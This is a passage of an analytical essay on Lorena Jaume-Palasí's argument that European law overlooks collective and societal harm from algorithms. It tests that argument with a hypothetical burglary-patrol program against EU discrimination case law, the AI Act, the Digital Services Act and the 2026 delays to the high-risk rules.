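Giving rights to groups would be difficult, though. As van der Sloot points out, a group that exists only because software sorted people into it is unstable and has no representative, and its members do not know they are a group. They may also want different things, as the residents of Northside do. He would rather regulate whoever holds the data, based on how much power the data gives them rather than whom it identifies. The burglary software would then need safeguards even though it used no personal data.

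One of Van der Sloot's precedents resembles the burglary case. In *Colon v. the Netherlands*, a man objected after Amsterdam designated an area where the police could search people at random. The court accepted him as a victim, partly because he might reasonably want to go there. Van der Sloot infers that the man did not need to show concrete harm. But the court also relied on the man's prosecution for refusing a search, and nothing comparable has happened to the burglary victim in Southside.

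In *Beyond the individual*, Nathalie Smuha (2021) distinguishes two kinds of harm that Jaume-Palasí tends to treat as one. Smuha defines collective harm as the sum of the harms to a group's members, such as the ten extra burglaries in Southside. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone shares. Even a Northside resident who benefits from the patrols has an interest in living in a city whose police protect all districts equally. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Courts could address much collective harm if they accepted statistics about a group as evidence, but compensating every victim in Southside would not repair general trust in the police.

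### The objection from discrimination law

European courts already accept such evidence in some cases. Jaume-Palasí writes that most legal cultures can address the collective dimension of discrimination in only a few areas of law, such as labour law. In the European Union, this claim was out of date long before 2019. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers education, healthcare, social protection, and goods and services, including housing, as well as employment. It prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Member states may allow claimants to prove this with statistics. Once the facts suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it.

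A director of a Belgian company that installed garage doors said publicly that it could not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. An equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. In *Feryn* (C-54/07, 2008), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that discrimination does not require an identifiable victim. The case concerned hiring, so it fits Jaume-Palasí's claim about labour law, but the directive it applied uses the same definition of discrimination in the other fields it covers.

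The better counterexample is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put the meters in a mostly Roma district on pylons, six to seven metres up, but installed them at 1.70 metres elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, thought her bills were too high but could not read her meter to check them. The company offered to send a vehicle with a lifting platform on written request. It justified the practice by citing illegal connections and tampering, which it said were common knowledge.

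The European Court of Justice (2015) said the practice was liable to be discriminatory and seemed disproportionate even if the company could prove tampering. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. Before that court ruled, the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*. The Bulgarian court had treated Nikolova as Roma, but she was not, according to University College Cork's summary, *C-83/14 CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia*. The directive protected her anyway, because she suffered from a practice aimed at the district. In *When all the people in a district are victims of race discrimination*, her barrister, Simon Cox (2015), called the ruling "a powerful tool for districts marginalized by powerful actors".

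*CHEZ* is especially awkward for Jaume-Palasí because she lists energy distribution among the sectors where discrimination will appear in future. The case involved hard infrastructure, a whole district and a shared disadvantage, and the court readily recognised the problem. She was writing about most legal cultures, though, not only the EU.

The ruling would probably not help Southside. If its residents are poor but ethnically mixed, the directive does not apply, because it covers only racial and ethnic origin. Even if most of them belonged to a minority, the directive might not cover policing, since EU law normally defines a "service" as something provided for payment. Residents would also have to discover that patrols were not coming, which is harder to notice than the meters on the pylons in Dupnitsa.

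The groups that profiling creates match the law's categories even less closely. Van der Sloot gives the example of a correlation between putting felt under chair legs and repaying debts. A lender who used it would disadvantage people who don't use felt, and no directive protects them. Perhaps none should, unless using felt also correlates with ethnicity or another protected trait. Jaume-Palasí's argument is strongest for groups like these and for public functions such as policing, and weakest for the goods and services that discrimination law already covers.

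### Borrowing from spatial planning

As a remedy, Jaume-Palasí proposes eight criteria for algorithmic systems, drawn from the rules that European governments use for physical infrastructure. Those rules include a policy framework for spatial planning that the EU adopted in 1999 and guiding principles that the Council of Europe's member states approved in 2000. Her criteria include social cohesion, diversity, stable and fair access to public services, a balanced economy, sustainability, and the needs of defence and civil protection.

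The criteria do direct attention to the right facts about the burglary software. A planner concerned with fair access would ask how many patrols each district gets, which no data protection authority had to ask. But whether the allocation is fair depends on the measure. The software gives Southside 38% of the patrols. That is too few if patrols should follow need, because Southside has 55% of the burglaries. If Southside had only a third of the city's residents, 38% would be more than its share by population.

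Other criteria conflict. Fair access seems to require more patrols in Southside, but if these bring more identity checks and wealthier residents move away, social cohesion may require fewer. To protect diversity, the planner would want to know whether minorities bear more of the burden. That means collecting data on ethnic origin, which the system's designers avoided and which data protection law treats as sensitive. Jaume-Palasí does not rank the criteria or say at what level a system fails them.

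Planning authorities face the same difficulty with roads and handle it largely through procedure. Jaume-Palasí recalls that public participation made the politics of infrastructure visible from the 1970s, but she adopts the planners' principles without their procedures. Smuha draws on procedures from environmental law, proposing that public bodies assess a system's effects on society and let people comment before they introduce it, and that an agency monitor those effects afterwards. Anyone could request information about a public system or challenge a decision that broke these rules, without proving personal harm, so a Southside resident could contest the patrol plan without showing that it caused her burglary.

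Smuha admits that harm to an interest like the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, and suggests breaking such interests into measurable parts. For the burglary software, the council could require that every district get at least 80% of the city's average patrols per estimated burglary. Southside has 38% of the patrols and 55% of the burglaries, which gives it about 70% of the average, so the software would fail this requirement. The council would have to choose and defend the 80% threshold, and it would need a survey to estimate unreported burglaries.

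## Ethics guidelines, European law and the AI Act, 2018 to 2026

Only a public authority can impose a threshold like that 80%. From 2017, Jaume-Palasí advised several such authorities on how to govern automated systems. Meanwhile, the European Union moved from voluntary ethics guidelines to binding law, most importantly the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties by level of risk.

### Advising governments

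On 14 November 2017, the Spanish government presented a group of nine experts on AI and big data that included Jaume-Palasí. According to Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital's *Constituido el Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data* (2017), the others included academics and people from the bank BBVA, Telefónica and the Vodafone Institute. They had six months to write a white paper on how public bodies and companies were using data. The government planned to draw on it for a code of ethics for the administration and a code of good practice for business, but the announcement mentions no penalty for breaking either code.

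A permanent advisory council followed in July 2020. The order in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2020) made the economy minister its chair and asked it to comment on the national AI strategy and advise on AI's effects on industry, administration and society. The council had 18 experts, according to CIT UPC's *Researcher Carme Torras, member of the new artificial intelligence advisory council* (2020). A biography at the Burg Hülshoff arts centre says the government appointed Jaume-Palasí that year.

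How her service ended is unclear. In March 2023 three researchers left the council after Spain agreed to host a branch of Adia Lab, a research centre created by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. One of them, Carles Sierra, said in AlgorithmWatch's *Abu Dhabi petrodollars land in European AI but opacity sparks criticism* that he would not accept a joint venture with a fund under a government known for violating human rights. He also objected that council members had learned of the deal from the media. The article does not name the other two researchers, and Jaume-Palasí may or may not have been one of them. Sierra's second objection applies to advisory bodies generally, since a minister who is required to listen to a council can still withhold information from it.

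An undated profile from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) lists Jaume-Palasí as chair of an expert group on hate speech. The group was part of a project on AI and free expression run by the OSCE's representative on freedom of the media.

The European Commission, too, started with voluntary rules. In June 2018 it appointed 52 experts, who published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* the following April. The guidelines contain seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Under the sixth, developers should consider effects on democracy and society at large, so official European ethics was not purely individualist even in 2019. But a bank, for example, could ignore all seven without consequence. The guidelines also recommend building values into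 a system's design. This fits poorly with the 2017 paper's rejection of programmed ethics, although most of the requirements are addressed to people and organisations.

### The 2021 interview

Jaume-Palasí comments most fully on European regulation in an interview with Carme Colomina in CIDOB's international yearbook (2021). The conversation dates from the pandemic, although the online copy's URL suggests 2024. Colomina asked about the EU's plans for online platforms, including the proposal that became the Digital Services Act.

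Jaume-Palasí answered that two ideas of law were about to collide. One, which she associated with Silicon Valley, treats every social problem as something technology can solve. The other, the Romano-Germanic legal tradition that prevails in most of Europe, requires lawmakers to establish which value a law protects before they write it, and to anticipate conflicts between rights and between the people who hold them. She thought the first idea was unrealistic, and that it was equally unrealistic to expect that regulating technical processes would also regulate the social conflicts they generate.

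In the burglary example, no technical standard, such as a rule that the software must be accurate, could settle whether patrols should follow need or population. Lawmakers would have to decide that first. But a law can be useful before anyone has agreed on its final purpose. For example, a duty to publish how many patrols each district gets would help both sides of that argument.

On consent, Jaume-Palasí compared digital technology to the first cars, which arrived in streets full of horses and pedestrians before there were traffic rules. People and rules adapted over time. With digital systems, she said, nobody yet knows what each individual needs to understand and decide. She therefore called any process that shifts the burden of judgement to users, such as a privacy consent form, "poco ético", or hardly ethical. Transparency is not enough, because users still can't be expected to judge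 the terms properly.

Jaume-Palasí's objection is persuasive for the mortgage applicant, who must sign to get the loan, but less so for someone choosing whether to share her running routes with friends. If regulators abolished consent there, they would have to make the choice for her. The objection works best against consent as the only safeguard.

Jaume-Palasí wanted the large platforms regulated as social infrastructure, "the agora of the 21st century", and not just as technology companies. She also warned against handing them public functions. She argued that critics can't complain that these companies lack ethics and also demand that they become judges of social reality. To protect free speech, she wanted the law to separate the state's powers clearly from the companies'. She added that democracies had never outsourced such functions for infrastructure, and pointed to universities and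 even governments, such as Bhutan's, that run on Google's services.

The historical claim is wrong, at least for physical infrastructure. Private companies have run toll motorways in Spain for decades, and England sold its water companies in 1989. A regulator or a contract usually limits prices and sets standards of service. This history is better support for her view that private infrastructure needs special duties than for keeping companies out.

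Jaume-Palasí didn't want platforms to decide what is true, because she thought that people who spread disinformation are mostly expressing identity and political loyalty, and that confronting them tends to radicalise them further. In her view, a democracy should create conditions in which people meet opinions unlike their own, rather than decide who is right.

She also warned that digital infrastructure built in an emergency will outlast it, as a motorway would, and preserve the inequalities the crisis has widened. Evidence from the pandemic is mixed on whether such systems last. Germany put its contact-tracing app into sleep mode in June 2023, but the same month the World Health Organization adopted the technology behind the EU's Covid certificate for a permanent global network.

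The interview does not cover the AI Act, general-purpose models or catastrophic risk, and searches in German and Spanish found no statement by her on the Act. The following comparison applies her arguments from 2019 and 2020 to the law, but she did not draw its conclusions herself.

### Burglary forecasts under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of that person's character. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

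Recital 42, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have done. According to the recital, the ban does not cover risk analysis that involves no profiling of individuals, such as customs software that uses known trafficking routes to predict where smugglers will hide drugs. The Commission applied the same reasoning to policing in its guidelines of February 2025. Forecasts about places are in principle outside the ban because they assess no specific person, but the ban may apply if the police then give someone a risk score based on where that person lives.

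So the ban would not help the residents of Southside, the hypothetical district that loses patrols because its burglary victims report less. The Act's next level of protection, for "high-risk" systems, probably wouldn't either. The police uses listed as high-risk in Annex III include tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, and tools that assess the past criminal behaviour of individuals or groups. A burglary forecast is about streets, and the list refers to "a natural person", although a lawyer could argue that the forecast estimates residents' risk of becoming victims.

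The Act may not cover the program in the example at all, because it applies only to AI. In its guide to the Act, the German business association DIHK contrasts AI with software that works by fixed rules of the form "if A occurs, then do B". The program follows such a rule when it divides patrols in proportion to reports. AlgorithmWatch's broader concept of automated decision-making, however, would include it.

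All this supports Jaume-Palasí's claim that European law overlooks harm without an identifiable victim. But the drafting history counts against her explanation that a habit of legal thought is responsible. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a broader ban, which covered risk assessments of "groups" as well as individuals and referred to location. European legislators were therefore able to write a rule about groups and places. Both elements were dropped in negotiations with governments, which suggests that politics, and not only legal habit, left Southside unprotected.

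### Groups and society in the Act

Other parts of the Act do cover groups. The ban on social scoring protects "groups of persons" as well as individuals, and Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance.

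The mortgage bank would have to carry out such an assessment. It would describe how it uses the score, how often and for how long, and identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they face. It would also state who supervises the system and what the bank will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would then notify the supervisory authority of the results. The duty applies before anyone has been injured, so it is an exception to methodological individualism.

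How much the assessment achieves depends on which groups the bank considers. It will probably list women, older people and migrants. It is less likely to list a group that only software would pick out, such as people who don't put felt under their chair legs. The preamble encourages organisations to involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't require it. Neither Article 27 nor Jaume-Palasí's eight planning criteria set a level of harm at which an organisation must stop using a system.

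Another provision, Article 10(5), partly answers the 2017 paper's objection that bans on using sensitive data can hide discrimination. It lets providers of high-risk systems process such data, including ethnic origin, where that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

The Act's broadest language concerns general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The Act defines "systemic risk" to include foreseeable harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

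No burglary program or credit score comes close to that figure. The Act therefore applies its broadest concept of harm to a few very large models, while Jaume-Palasí's examples are mostly modest systems that many people can't avoid. The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, narrows the focus further. It requires developers who sign it to examine four risks in every case: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination against a district is not one of the four, though developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

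Enforcement is less individualist than one would expect from her account. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the supervisory authority, even if they haven't been harmed. Article 110 adds the Act to the EU's directive on representative actions, which allows approved organisations to sue on behalf of consumers. An organisation that seeks only an order to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss. A consumer association could therefore sue a bank that failed in a duty it owed to borrowers, but it couldn't sue the police on behalf of the residents of Southside, because the directive covers consumers' claims against traders.

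### Platforms as infrastructure

The Digital Services Act comes closer to what she asked for in 2021. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Basing these duties on the number of users, rather than on whether a service processes personal data, treats large services much like infrastructure.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. Article 35 requires the companies to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing how they rank posts. Independent auditors check compliance, and approved researchers can request data. The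 Commission supervises the largest services and in 2023 launched a centre for algorithmic transparency to provide technical expertise.

A ranking system that slowly made public debate less varied could fall under Article 34 even if no user could show that it had injured her. Jaume-Palasí said European law was badly equipped to deal with this kind of harm. Article 34 covers a service's effects on public debate, whereas data protection law would apply to how the platform handled each user's data.

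But the company itself makes the first assessment of what threatens public debate. Platforms also have to decide on users' notices about illegal content, with appeals available afterwards. Her warning about turning companies into judges still applies here, though sending every disputed post to court would overwhelm the courts. The duty is also hard to enforce, because there is no agreed measure of healthy debate. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned more concrete failings: misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

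### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act took effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties, and people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

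In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It wanted the start date to depend on when standards became available, with a final deadline. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. On that timetable, the mortgage bank does not yet have to carry out an Article 27 assessment.

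| Rule | Who has the duty | Concern beyond the individual | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | Police and their suppliers | None; it covers predictions about a person | Applies since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, banks, some insurers | Groups likely to feel the effects | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Society as a whole | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
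| AI Act, Article 110 | Traders | Collective interests of consumers | Applies since August 2026, but most high-risk duties are not yet there to enforce |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | The largest platforms and search engines | Elections, public debate, public health | Applies since 2023 |

The delay mainly affects the rules closest to Jaume-Palasí's concerns about credit scores and public services. Platforms and providers of the largest AI models already have duties towards society, but an employment office that uses software to rank jobseekers has another year before it must consider which groups the software disadvantages. Until then, discrimination and data protection law still apply to the office.

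### Individual rights and lighter rules

Individual rights let people catch errors that a study of groups would miss. Suppose a credit bureau attaches a stranger's debt to one file in every thousand, at the same rate for every ethnic group, sex and district. An auditor who compared refusal rates between groups would find nothing wrong. An affected applicant could find the mistake by requesting her file, and the GDPR entitles her to have it corrected. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, though it will probably have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

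Rights also protect people from their own group. A young man whom police keep stopping shouldn't need his neighbours' agreement to object, even if the patrols make their district safer. In the CIDOB interview, Jaume-Palasí said the need to protect individuals against the collective was evident. She complained that democracies lack comparable methods for regulating the common good.

The argument for lighter regulation starts from the number of laws that already apply. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based partly on interviews with organisations, describes particular difficulties where the AI Act overlaps with the rules on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small and medium-sized companies often struggle to work out which rules cover a given use and how to show that they comply with all of them. A large bank can hire lawyers to do this, but a small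 lender may instead buy its scoring from a big supplier. That would make the market more dependent on a few systems, and such dependence turns software into infrastructure.

Duties towards society are also harder to comply with than duties towards a person. A company can tell whether it has answered a customer's request for her data, but not whether it has done enough for public debate. That uncertainty is a good reason to limit such duties to organisations with great reach or public power, and to set measurable targets where possible, but a weaker reason to ignore effects on groups altogether. The mortgage bank may already have to assess its scoring under data protection law, and Article 27 lets it build on that assessment. Checking which groups the score disadvantages would then add fairly little work, provided the regulators accept one document for both.
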